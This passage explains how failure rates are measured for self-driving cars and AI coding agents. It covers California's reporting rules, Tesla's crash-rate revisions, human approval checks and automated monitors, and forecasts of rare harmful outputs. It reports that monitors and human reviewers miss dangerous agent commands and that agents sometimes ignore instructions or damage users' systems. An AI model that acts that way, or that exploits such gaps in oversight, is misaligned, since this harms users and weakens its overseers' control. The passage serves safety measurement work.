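If the other driver reacts in 0.7 seconds, their car stops after 29.25 metres and the replay shows a near miss. If they take one second, their car needs 33.75 metres to stop and hits the automated car at about 15 mph. The recording doesn't show which reaction time is right, because the real driver never had to react to a blocked lane.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that understanding human reactions correctly is critical to determining whether a simulation ends in a collision. The simulated car must also respond like the real one, so Waymo uses closed-course tests to check, for instance, that simulated hard braking matches the actual car's. Waymo doesn't think either simulation or real driving is enough on its own to decide whether a system is ready.

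A rate estimated from replays also leaves out faults that the driver ignored, because each replay begins with a takeover. A replay of a few seconds may also miss a problem that develops slowly, such as a car entering the wrong lane and getting stuck there. Outsiders would need access to the recordings and the simulator to check the results.

### The metric that replaced disengagements

California dropped disengagement reporting when its new rules took effect on 28 April 2026. A company testing with a safety driver must instead report each time the driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* defines the failure as a malfunction in the automated system, or elsewhere in the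 vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of that work "on a sustained basis". The definition includes cases in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited".

The California DMV says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagements often happen for routine or discretionary reasons, and that it no longer considers them the most meaningful measure of safety performance. It accepted the industry's argument that, of the available measures, disengagements had the least direct connection with safety. The department describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary ones. The rule's wording was narrower, but companies and drivers had applied it in different ways.

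California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly reports. Because the last full disengagement reports ended in November 2025, takeovers in the nine months before 26 August seem to fall outside both the old and new reporting series. The two series also count different events, so an analyst shouldn't join them into one trend.

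The new rules extend to deployed vehicles and add other measures, along with the mileage reports described earlier.

| | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly for Level 3 |
| Immobilisations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly for Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |

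An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and someone must retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. Companies testing these cars must report how long the car was stopped and whether it was on rail tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle. According to the Assembly paper, the DMV previously learned of such stops only from social media and the news. San Francisco's transport authority warned in 2023 that reported stops were probably a fraction of the total, because most happened late at night when few people were around to notice.

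In a hard-braking event, the system slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Events count only where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher, which excludes many city streets. The company must also report what kind of object made the system brake, with "no recognized object" as one option. The count alone includes both braking for a real hazard, such as a child, and braking for nothing, and this entry should help investigators separate the two.

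### How much discretion remains

Companies could previously leave out a system failure if a simulation of it ended harmlessly. The new rule requires them to report it whatever the simulation predicts. They must also give the time and exact location of each event and assign causes from a fixed list. Khan and colleagues had blamed the lack of standard categories for much of the variation between companies' descriptions.

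But in testing, a failure still counts only if the safety driver takes over. In the example of the two drivers, suppose all 10 faults qualify as system failures. The cautious driver's 40 harmless takeovers no longer count, so that company reports 10 events and gets the correct figure of 1,000 miles per failure. The permissive driver's company still reports four and gets 2,500. Although the two systems are identical, the permissive driver's figure is still 2.5 times as high, down from 12.5 times.

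Companies must also decide what counts as a malfunction. A car may misjudge where a cyclist is heading even though all its hardware and software are working as designed. Khan and colleagues summarise a study of more than 2,500 disengagement reports from 2021 that attributed 69% to shortcomings of this general kind and 14% to outright faults in software, hardware or other systems. If the 10 faults in the example divide in the same proportions, about eight are shortcomings and two are outright faults. A company that counted only the outright faults would report 5,000 miles per failure, even with the cautious driver.

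The words "degraded or inhibited" and the list of causes, which includes weather and the actions of other road users, favour a broader reading of the definition, while "malfunction" and "on a sustained basis" favour a narrower one. Until the DMV or an outside auditor checks how companies apply the definition, two companies' failure rates could differ because they interpret it differently. The hard-braking measure leaves less to judgement because its thresholds are physical. The section on system failures requires companies to report them to the DMV but doesn't require the DMV to publish the reports, so outsiders may lose the regular public record that was the old reports' main strength.

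## Sorting failures and use by level of autonomy

A safety driver who takes over in time prevents a crash, and a programmer who rejects a dangerous command prevents the damage it would have done. The harm that still occurs depends on both the system and the person:

harm rate under supervision = λ × q

Here λ is the rate of system errors that would cause harm if nobody stepped in, and q is the chance that the supervisor fails to catch such an error. With no supervisor, q is 1 and the harm rate equals λ.

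Suppose system A makes 100 of these errors per million miles and its drivers catch 99% of them. System B makes 5 per million miles and drives unsupervised.

| | A, supervised | B, unsupervised | A, supervisor removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per million miles | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Chance that nobody catches an error | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Harms per million miles | 1 | 5 | 100 |

A's harm rate is a fifth of B's, although A makes 20 times as many errors. If A's owner removed the driver because the harm rate was low, harm would rise a hundredfold. The owner can't predict this increase from the supervised rate alone, because one harm per million miles could also come from a system that makes two errors per million miles and has drivers who catch half of them.

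Harm can also rise while the system improves. If A's error rate halved but its drivers became less attentive and missed 3% of errors instead of 1%, the harm rate would rise from 1 to 1.5 per million miles. The formula leaves out harm that the supervisor causes, such as a crash during an unnecessary takeover, so an analyst has to add that harm separately.

### Measuring how often people miss errors

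Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured q for a coding agent. Claude Code can ask its user to approve each action before taking it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, so q was about 0.86. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

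With q at 0.864, removing human approval would raise the harm rate by only 16% (1 / 0.864 ≈ 1.16), compared with a hundredfold for system A. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. Ordinary users approve 97% of requests, but most requests are probably for safe commands, so we can't infer from this rate how often users approve harmful ones.

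Anthropic also gave the same 1,053 commands to "auto mode", an automated check that replaces human approval. It blocked 937 and missed 116, so q was 0.11. The testers caught only six of those 116, so both checks together would have let 110 through. Multiplying the two values of q predicts about 100, but that assumes the checks miss commands independently, and here they tended to miss the same ones.

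### Tesla's revised crash rates

Changing how miles are grouped can alter a published crash rate even if the cars drive the same way. Tesla has published quarterly crash rates since 2018 for cars using Autopilot, its Level 2 system, and for cars driven without it. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, examined what happened when Tesla changed its categories.

Tesla originally reported three rates: with Autopilot engaged, without Autopilot but with active safety features (such as automatic emergency braking and lane departure warnings), and without either. In the second quarter of 2021, it switched to two categories, "using Autopilot technology" and "not using Autopilot technology", and in January 2023 it revised all the earlier reports to match.

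The second new category should combine the last two old ones. Tesla didn't publish the number of miles in each, but the rates are enough to work out the shares. Let M be the miles driven without Autopilot in a quarter, and w the share of those miles with active safety features on. If R₁ is the crash rate with the features and R₂ the rate without them, the total number of crashes is

w × M × R₁ + (1 − w) × M × R₂

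Dividing by M gives the combined rate, R, which is an average of the two old rates weighted by miles:

R = w × R₁ + (1 − w) × R₂

Solving for w gives

w = (R − R₂) / (R₁ − R₂)

For the first quarter of 2020, the old rates were 44.1 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 64.1 without. The revised combined rate was 61.3:

w = (61.3 − 64.1) / (44.1 − 64.1) = 0.14

This implies that drivers had active safety features on for only 14% of their non-Autopilot miles. Yet a Tesla turns on automatic emergency braking at the start of every drive, and drivers who don't want it must switch it off in a menu each time. Goodall cites a survey of cars brought in for servicing that found 93% of front crash prevention systems switched on. If 93% were also the right share for Tesla's miles, the combined rate would have been about 45.5 instead of 61.3.

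The difference affects the comparison with Autopilot, whose revised rate for that quarter was 20.6. The rate without Autopilot was 3.0 times as high using Tesla's figure and would have been 2.2 times as high using 45.5. Neither ratio isolates the effect of Autopilot, because people used it mostly on freeways at the time.

In eight of the 11 quarters that Goodall could check, the revised rate was higher than both of the old ones. (In one of the eight, it equals the higher old rate to one decimal place.) For the third quarter of 2019, old rates of 37.0 and 54.9 became a combined rate of 64.1:

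w = (64.1 − 54.9) / (37.0 − 54.9) = −0.51

The share of miles driven with a feature on cannot be −51%. An average must lie between the two numbers it combines, so Tesla must have changed the underlying crashes or miles as well as the categories. Tesla said it had found duplicate events, crashes in which no airbag or other restraint deployed, and invalid or duplicated mileage records. The Autopilot rates also changed, by between −10.8% and +12.7%, although that category's definition had stayed essentially the same.

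The 14% is also uncertain, because the calculation assumes that these corrections barely affected the quarter. If they had raised both old rates by 10%, w would be 42%. For w to reach 93%, they would have had to raise both rates by about 35%.

Goodall considers three explanations. The first is that Tesla counted a mile as having active safety features only if every feature was running. He rejects this because one feature works only below 10 mph and another only above 40 mph, so no mile could qualify. Tesla may have used another rule, such as requiring a minimum number of features, but outsiders can't check this.

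The third possibility is that some crashes and miles with active safety features are missing from the revised figures. Goodall finds limited support for this in how much the rates varied. If people drove six times as many miles without the features as with them, the rate without them should have varied less. It varied more, with a standard deviation of 21.6% of its average, against 14.7% for the rate with the features. This is weak evidence, since the cars and their software were changing throughout the period. None of the three explanations is established. Goodall discloses that he has been a paid expert witness for people suing Tesla.

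Tesla could resolve the question by publishing the crashes and miles in each category before and after the revision.

### What counts as driverless in federal crash reports

The SGO data have a field for the type of driver or operator, which seems to make it easy to separate driverless crashes from supervised ones. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, defines "None" as meaning that no individual is responsible for any part of the driving. "Remote (Commercial / Test)" means that someone outside the vehicle can drive it, act as a fallback or assist it.

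A driverless car with remote staff could be entered as either "None" or "Remote". *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that Waymo enters "None" for its driverless cars, while Cruise always entered "Remote". For crashes from 2021 to 2024, the choice of filter has a large effect.

| Entries counted as driverless | Waymo crashes | Other companies' crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None" only | 455 | 1 | 456 |
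| "None" or "Remote" | 455 | 121 | 576 |

An analyst who kept only "None" could mistake data on Waymo for data on the whole driverless industry. Under this filter, dividing Cruise's crashes by its driverless miles would give a crash rate of zero. The wider filter restores the missing companies but may also include crashes in which a person was driving remotely. Jang therefore reports results under both definitions.

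### Systems switched off just before a crash

Another field records whether an automated system was engaged, but because of the SGO's 30-second window, a "yes" doesn't establish whether the system was driving at impact. Jang used a language model to read the companies' descriptions of 2,668 crashes they had recorded as "engaged", and it classified 174 (6.5%) as not engaged. The company's record and the model's classification can both be correct if a person took over within the 30 seconds.

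Sorting crashes by who was driving at impact would attribute some crashes the system caused to people, since a person may take over too late to prevent them. When the timing of the takeover is known, an analyst can report a range. If 100 reports include 80 crashes with the system engaged at impact, eight in which a person took over in the last five seconds, and 12 with an earlier takeover, the system was involved in between 80 and 100 crashes. Including the eight late takeovers gives a reasonable central figure of 88, though some of the other 12 might also have involved the system.

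The miles must match the analyst's definition of which crashes count. If the analyst includes crashes from the 30 seconds after each use of a system, the exposure must include the miles driven in those 30 seconds. At 60 mph, that adds half a mile per use, or 5% if people use the system for ten miles at a time. The percentage is larger for shorter stretches.

In its April 2026 letter to NHTSA, IIHS asked for a record of the exact level of automation in use immediately before impact. It also asked NHTSA to separate remote driving, in which a person directly controls the vehicle, from remote assistance, in which a person advises it.

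### Remote operators

Remote assistance differs from the supervision in the formula. Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The agents answer requests from the cars and don't watch for mistakes, so they can help when a car detects a problem, but q is still 1 for errors the car doesn't detect.

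Remote staff can also introduce errors. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this one followed it. Classifying the event as only a system error or a human error would leave out part of the cause.

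Tesla lets remote staff drive its robotaxis at up to 10 mph as a last resort. In May 2026, a Tesla in Houston stopped on a dead-end road and needed help to leave. A remote operator drove it into a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In two earlier crashes, remote operators hit a metal fence and a construction barricade.

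By November, Tesla had reported 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, including five in which a remote operator was driving. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, by the pseudonymous commentator Motorhead (2026), found that Tesla had listed its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five. Two of the reports didn't mark a remote operator in the driver field, so only their written descriptions showed that one was driving. A count based on the "engaged" field would attribute all five crashes to the system, and a search of the driver field for remote operators would find only three.

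An estimate of passengers' risk should include all 43 crashes, but a rate for the software's own driving errors should leave out these five. A rate for how often the software gets stuck should include at least four of the five, because the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over.

The five crashes don't show how dangerous remote driving is without a count of how often operators took over. Five crashes in 1,000 takeovers would be a rate of 0.5%, while five in 20 would be 25%. Interventions that went well would not appear in crash reports, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in a Tesla crash report ended in a collision doesn't help estimate that rate.

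Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to disclose the frequency. Aurora replied only that it "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo told Markey that it keeps detailed internal figures, so at least one company has the missing exposure data.

### How closely people supervise AI agents

AI agents have no universally reported equivalent of the SAE levels for driving automation. The same agent can ask for approval before every action in one session and run on its own for an hour in the next. Usage data from 2026 give some idea of how common each level of autonomy is.

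In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking every action in advance and instead step in when something needs correcting.

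Users interrupt agents for reasons other than errors, so interruptions, like disengagements, are not a count of errors. In Anthropic's data, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others stopped the agent because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

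*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside the company, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who agreed to make their records public. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work afterwards in about 46%, so a count of interruptions alone would miss most of the supervision. These programmers may not be typical, because they are early adopters who know that others can read their sessions.

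Most turns are short. The median was about 20 seconds in the SWE-chat data and 45 seconds in Anthropic's. One turn in a thousand lasted at least 55 minutes in SWE-chat and more than 45 minutes in Anthropic's January data. Anthropic's figure had nearly doubled over about three months, and it then declined somewhat.

The number of actions a model takes between a person's messages depends less on the model's speed than its running time does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found an average of about 10 actions per message in about 400,000 sessions. The average was about 8 when the user made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do.

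That study left out non-interactive use, in which programs start the agent and no person takes part in the conversation, although this makes up "a substantial share of activity". The figures on approvals and interruptions also come from interactive sessions, so the least supervised use is largely missing from all of these data.

Anthropic's data on business customers include some of this use. Some form of human involvement appeared in 73% of agent actions, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Anthropic treats such figures as upper limits because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But a customer may also review the work later in a way that Anthropic can't see.

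Approval settings are also a poor guide to the quality of supervision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that a permission request doesn't ensure that the user understands it or considers the consequences. An analyst could sort sessions into those with human approval of each action, those with an automated check, and those with neither, and separately record whether anyone was watching.

### From shares of use to failure rates

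Anthropic's August article says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Suppose an analyst has 60 failure reports, 40 of them from such sessions, and both kinds of failure are equally likely to be reported. Dividing each group's failures by its share of sessions gives the ratio of the two failure rates:

(40 / 0.25) / (20 / 0.75) = 6

The analyst needs the share of use in the same unit as the failure rate. Sessions without checks appear to fail six times as often as sessions with checks, but if they contain three times as many actions on average, they account for half of all actions, and their failure rate per action is only twice as high.

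Comparisons between levels of autonomy also depend on which sessions are in the denominator. Anthropic reports that, among sessions its safety software had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. If the software flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and one in 250 auto-mode sessions, the rates over all sessions would be 63 and 96 per million, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Anthropic's article doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

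### When only the mix changes

A failure rate that pools supervised and unattended use can rise even if neither kind becomes riskier. Suppose agents cause one failure per 1,000 supervised tasks and ten per 1,000 unattended tasks. If the unattended share of tasks grows from 20% in the first year to 50% in the second, the pooled rate rises from 2.8 to 5.5 failures per 1,000 tasks.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, same rates | Year 2, both rates 30% lower |
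|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks unattended | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Failures per 1,000 supervised tasks | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Failures per 1,000 unattended tasks | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Failures per 1,000 tasks overall | 2.8 | 5.5 | 3.85 |

The overall rate almost doubles if only the mix changes. It still rises by 38% if both kinds of use also become 30% safer. To remove the effect of the mix, the analyst can apply the second year's rates to the first year's shares. This gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 7 = 1.96 failures per 1,000 tasks, which is 30% below the first year's 2.8. This method, called standardisation, works only if the tasks within each group stay similar. If people start giving agents harder tasks to do unattended, the rate for unattended use can rise without any change in the agents.

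Baumann and colleagues provide real rates for a related split, based on who wrote the code. They used a program to scan for security flaws and counted new flaws per 1,000 lines added. The rate was 0.47 when an agent wrote at least 99% of the code, 0.15 when a person and an agent both wrote some, and 0.12 when a person wrote all of it. Over eight months, the first group's share of sessions grew from under 20% to over 50%.

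If those percentages were shares of lines and the remaining lines all came from joint work, the overall rate would have risen from 0.21 to 0.31 flaws per 1,000 lines, or by 45%, with no change in any group. But they are shares of sessions. The formula from the Tesla analysis can estimate the share of lines. Across the whole dataset the rate was 0.13, so if that figure pools the lines from all three groups, the largest possible share for almost entirely agent-written code is

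(0.13 − 0.12) / (0.47 − 0.12) ≈ 3%

Rounding in the published rates could raise this to about 6%, which is still far below that group's 41% share of sessions. The growth in agent-written sessions would therefore have changed the overall rate much less than the session shares suggest. The groups are also based on who wrote the code, not how closely anyone supervised it, and users objected to the agent's work about equally often in every group.

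A change in a product's settings can quickly shift the mix of autonomy levels in use. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, except for users who had chosen another default. Failure reports from before and after that date therefore come from different mixes of sessions with human approval, automated checks and no checks. An analyst should compare failure rates before and after the change within each of these groups, or at least not treat a jump in the pooled rate that month as a change in the model.

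## Measuring rates from sampled logs and tests

A company that can read its own logs can calculate a failure rate without an outside estimate of exposure. If reviewers draw 100,000 conversations at random and find 50 failures, the rate is 50 per 100,000, whether the system handled a million conversations that month or a billion. The company needs the total only to estimate how many failures occurred altogether.

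### What a random sample can detect

The precision of the rate depends mainly on how many failures the reviewers find. Fifty failures in 100,000 conversations are consistent with a true rate between about 37 and 66 per 100,000. For rarer failures, the sample may contain none at all. The chance that a sample of n conversations includes at least one failure is

1 − (1 − λ)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−λn)

| True rate per 100,000 | Expected failures in a sample of 100,000 | Chance of at least one |
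|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the 95% row to describe what their sample of 100,000 could reveal. Finding no failures in a sample sets an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

Reviewers may not recognise a new kind of failure from one example. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues assumed that they would notice a new type of misbehaviour in their ChatGPT audit only if it appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each type. To meet that target, a type must have about 20 expected occurrences, so with a sample of roughly 700,000 they could reliably detect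 only behaviours more common than 2.9 per 100,000.

The sample also has to be drawn at random from the population the rate describes. A random sample of conversations over-represents heavy users, so it can't directly give the share of users affected. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so their rates describe only the remaining traffic.

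Reviewers can find more failures by deliberately oversampling risky conversations, provided they correct for it afterwards. Imagine that 1% of conversations concern a risky topic, and reviewers take half of their 100,000 from that 1%. They find 100 failures among the risky conversations (0.2%) and one among the others (0.002%). The raw rate is 101 per 100,000, but weighting each group by its share of use gives

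0.01 × 0.2% + 0.99 × 0.002% ≈ 0.004%

or 4 per 100,000. Half of that estimate comes from a single failure in the ordinary conversations, so reading more of the risky ones would barely improve it.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

The national self-harm estimate described earlier relies on figures that OpenAI took from ChatGPT's logs and published in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI reported two shares for each of three kinds of distress.

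| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Among 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people twice. The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of potential planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

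These percentages measure how often users show signs of distress, not how often ChatGPT responds badly or causes the distress. They also cover only a single week. The yearly share could range from 0.15%, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if different people did each week.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign, asked outside clinicians to review them, and estimated how much of its traffic matched. It called the results preliminary and warned that they might change substantially as its definitions, methods and users changed. The announcement gives no sample sizes, margins of error or error rates for the detector.

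OpenAI reported that ChatGPT responses about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards became about 65% less frequent. This relative reduction doesn't give a failure rate, since the rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. In a separate test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of unsatisfactory replies fell from 23% to 9%. OpenAI cautions that error rates on its tests don't represent average traffic because it built the tests from hard cases. Replies are also difficult for people to judge, and clinicians who rated the same ones agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

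OpenAI has apparently not updated the shares. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February but included no new figures on distress.

The closest figures from another company concern Anthropic's Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to rate about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They measured potential because a log seldom shows what the user later believed or did. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Milder disempowerment potential appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70, according to The Decoder, so the measured rate depends heavily on where the researchers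 set the threshold.

Sharma and colleagues also recorded emotional attachment to Claude, which The Decoder reports at 1 in 1,200 interactions, or 0.083%. This isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.15%, which is a share of users. If each person had ten conversations a week, attachment in 0.083% of conversations could involve anywhere from 0.083% of users (if it appeared in all of their conversations) to 0.83% (if it appeared in only one conversation each). The two companies also defined attachment differently, so we can't tell from these figures which chatbot's users are more attached to it.

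Disempowerment potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users chose to give feedback on, but Sharma and colleagues note that the kinds of people giving feedback may have changed.

### Correcting for detector error

No one can read millions of conversations by hand, so companies use automated detectors. A detector's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags. Its specificity is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The conversations it flags are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

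flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The following table applies this to a flagged share of 0.15%, with an invented sensitivity of 80%.

| Specificity | True share | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.125% | 67% |
| 99.90% | 0.063% | 33% |
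| 99.85% | 0% | 0% |

A change of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity can therefore reduce the estimate to zero. Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 99.95%, raising sensitivity from 60% to 95% lowers the estimated true share only from 0.17% to 0.11%. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where a very accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepted some false alarms to catch more real cases, but didn't say whether it had corrected the published percentages for them.

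Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of work. If a detector wrongly flags 10 of 10,000 conversations that reviewers know are harmless, its estimated specificity is 99.90%, but chance alone means the true specificity could be anywhere from about 99.82% to 99.95%. The true share could then be anything from zero to 0.13%.

It is usually easier to check the flagged conversations. If reviewers read 300 of them and find that 200 are real cases, the detector's precision is 67%, and

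true share = flagged share × precision / sensitivity = 0.15% × 0.67 / 0.8 ≈ 0.125%

This avoids having to measure specificity, but not sensitivity. In this example, the detector misses one real case in every 4,000 conversations, so reviewers would have to read about 40,000 unflagged conversations to find ten missed cases.

The correction must use error rates for the same unit as the flagged share. A detector that checks individual messages might have a specificity of 99.999%, meaning it wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. If each user sends 100 harmless messages in a week, counting everyone with a flagged message would wrongly include about 0.1% of users.

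False alarms also make trends look flatter. With specificity at 99.95% and sensitivity at 80%, halving the true share from 0.125% to 0.063% would reduce the flagged share from 0.15% to 0.10%, a fall of only a third.

### Failures in coding-agent logs

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions that programmers had made public. They counted a failure only if the programmer objected to or corrected something the agent did. A language model first flagged 29,896 episodes, then kept 16,118 of them after a second check. Two experts read 200 of the episodes it kept and judged 93% to be genuine. Without the second check, the count would have been 85% higher.

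The result is about 78 failure episodes per 100 sessions. Some sessions had several, so the share of sessions with at least one is lower than 78%. A session was more likely to contain an episode if the previous session on the same project had one (52% compared with 34%). If those probabilities held throughout, about 41% of sessions contained at least one episode. Because of this clustering, the 20,574 sessions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, so a margin of error that treated them as independent would be too narrow.

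Most of the failures only wasted the programmer's time or reduced their trust. The researchers recorded system damage in 1,372 episodes, or one for every 15 sessions. In 11 cases, or one per 1,870 sessions, the damage was hard to reverse. The count of 11 is especially uncertain because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time, and a few misclassified episodes could double the count.

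The unit again affects the comparison between products. Agents built into code editors had 0.132 episodes per user message, 2.6 times the rate of 0.051 for agents run from the command line. Command-line sessions tend to be longer, so the gap per session is smaller. The published breakdown implies about 0.85 episodes per editor session and 0.68 per command-line session, a ratio of 1.25.

The definition of failure affects the measured rate even more. More than two-thirds of the command-line sessions came from the SWE-chat project. In about 6,000 of that project's sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that users objected to the agent's work in 41% of turns. (Their earlier figure of 46% comes from a larger set of sessions.) That rate is eight times the 0.051 episodes per message that Tang and colleagues found. Several objections can belong to one episode, and Tang and colleagues discarded complaints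 that the log didn't clearly support.

Their method also misses errors that programmers fixed without comment or never noticed. Programmers are more likely to object when an agent ignores an explicit instruction than when it makes a small coding mistake they can easily fix themselves. The measured relative frequency of different failures therefore partly reflects which ones people mention.

A company can monitor its own staff's agents more closely. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding-agent runs over five months. The monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level. If there were at least 20 million runs, the rate was at most about 50 moderate alerts per million. Many alerts came from staff deliberately trying to provoke misbehaviour, so the rate in ordinary work was lower, not counting failures the monitor missed. The monitor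 flagged every case that employees reported separately, but both could miss a well-hidden failure.

### From a test result to a rate in use

Someone without logs may still be able to test the system. A test result becomes a failure rate only when combined with how often the tested situation arises:

failure rate in use = frequency of the situation × chance of failure in it

An agent might delete a needed file in 3 of 200 test runs with a full disk, a rate of 1.5%. If the disk is full in one real session in 500, this failure occurs 30 times per million sessions, but if it is full in one in 50,000, the failure occurs 0.3 times per million. Another 20,000 test runs would make the 1.5% more precise, but if testers don't know which of these frequencies is right, the rate per million sessions is still uncertain by a factor of 100. To get the agent's overall failure rate, they would also have to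 add up the rates for every situation in which it can fail, including any they didn't think of.

With production data, the formula can be used in reverse to estimate how often a model responds badly in a given situation. Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave 3.7 bad replies about self-harm per 100,000 ChatGPT replies. OpenAI had earlier reported that about 0.05% of messages, or 50 per 100,000, showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Dividing 3.7 by 50 suggests that about 7% of replies in such situations were bad. This estimate is rough because the two numbers cover different periods and models and use different definitions.

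### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A small test can miss failures that will appear among millions of uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict them from a test in which nothing goes wrong. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has some probability of producing the bad behaviour, even if it is tiny. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability, p. The method has three steps:

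1. Measure p for each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such queries are. Then extend the line to rarer queries than the test contained.

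The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by a constant. Suppose the worst query in a typical 100 has a p of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast assumes that it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | p for the worst query | Source |
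|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.22% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts asking several Claude models for dangerous chemical or biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result from up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), which suggests that some forecasts missed by far more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a company to release an unsafe model.

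Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, with one answer per query, were off by an average factor of about 20 when based on 1,000 test queries. To make this forecast, the analyst must know how many queries people will send. If the average query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 10% in 100,000 queries, 63% in a million, and almost 100% in 10 million. The count should include only queries like those in the test, such as attempts to obtain a particular recipe, rather than the system's total traffic. An outsider would rarely know that number.

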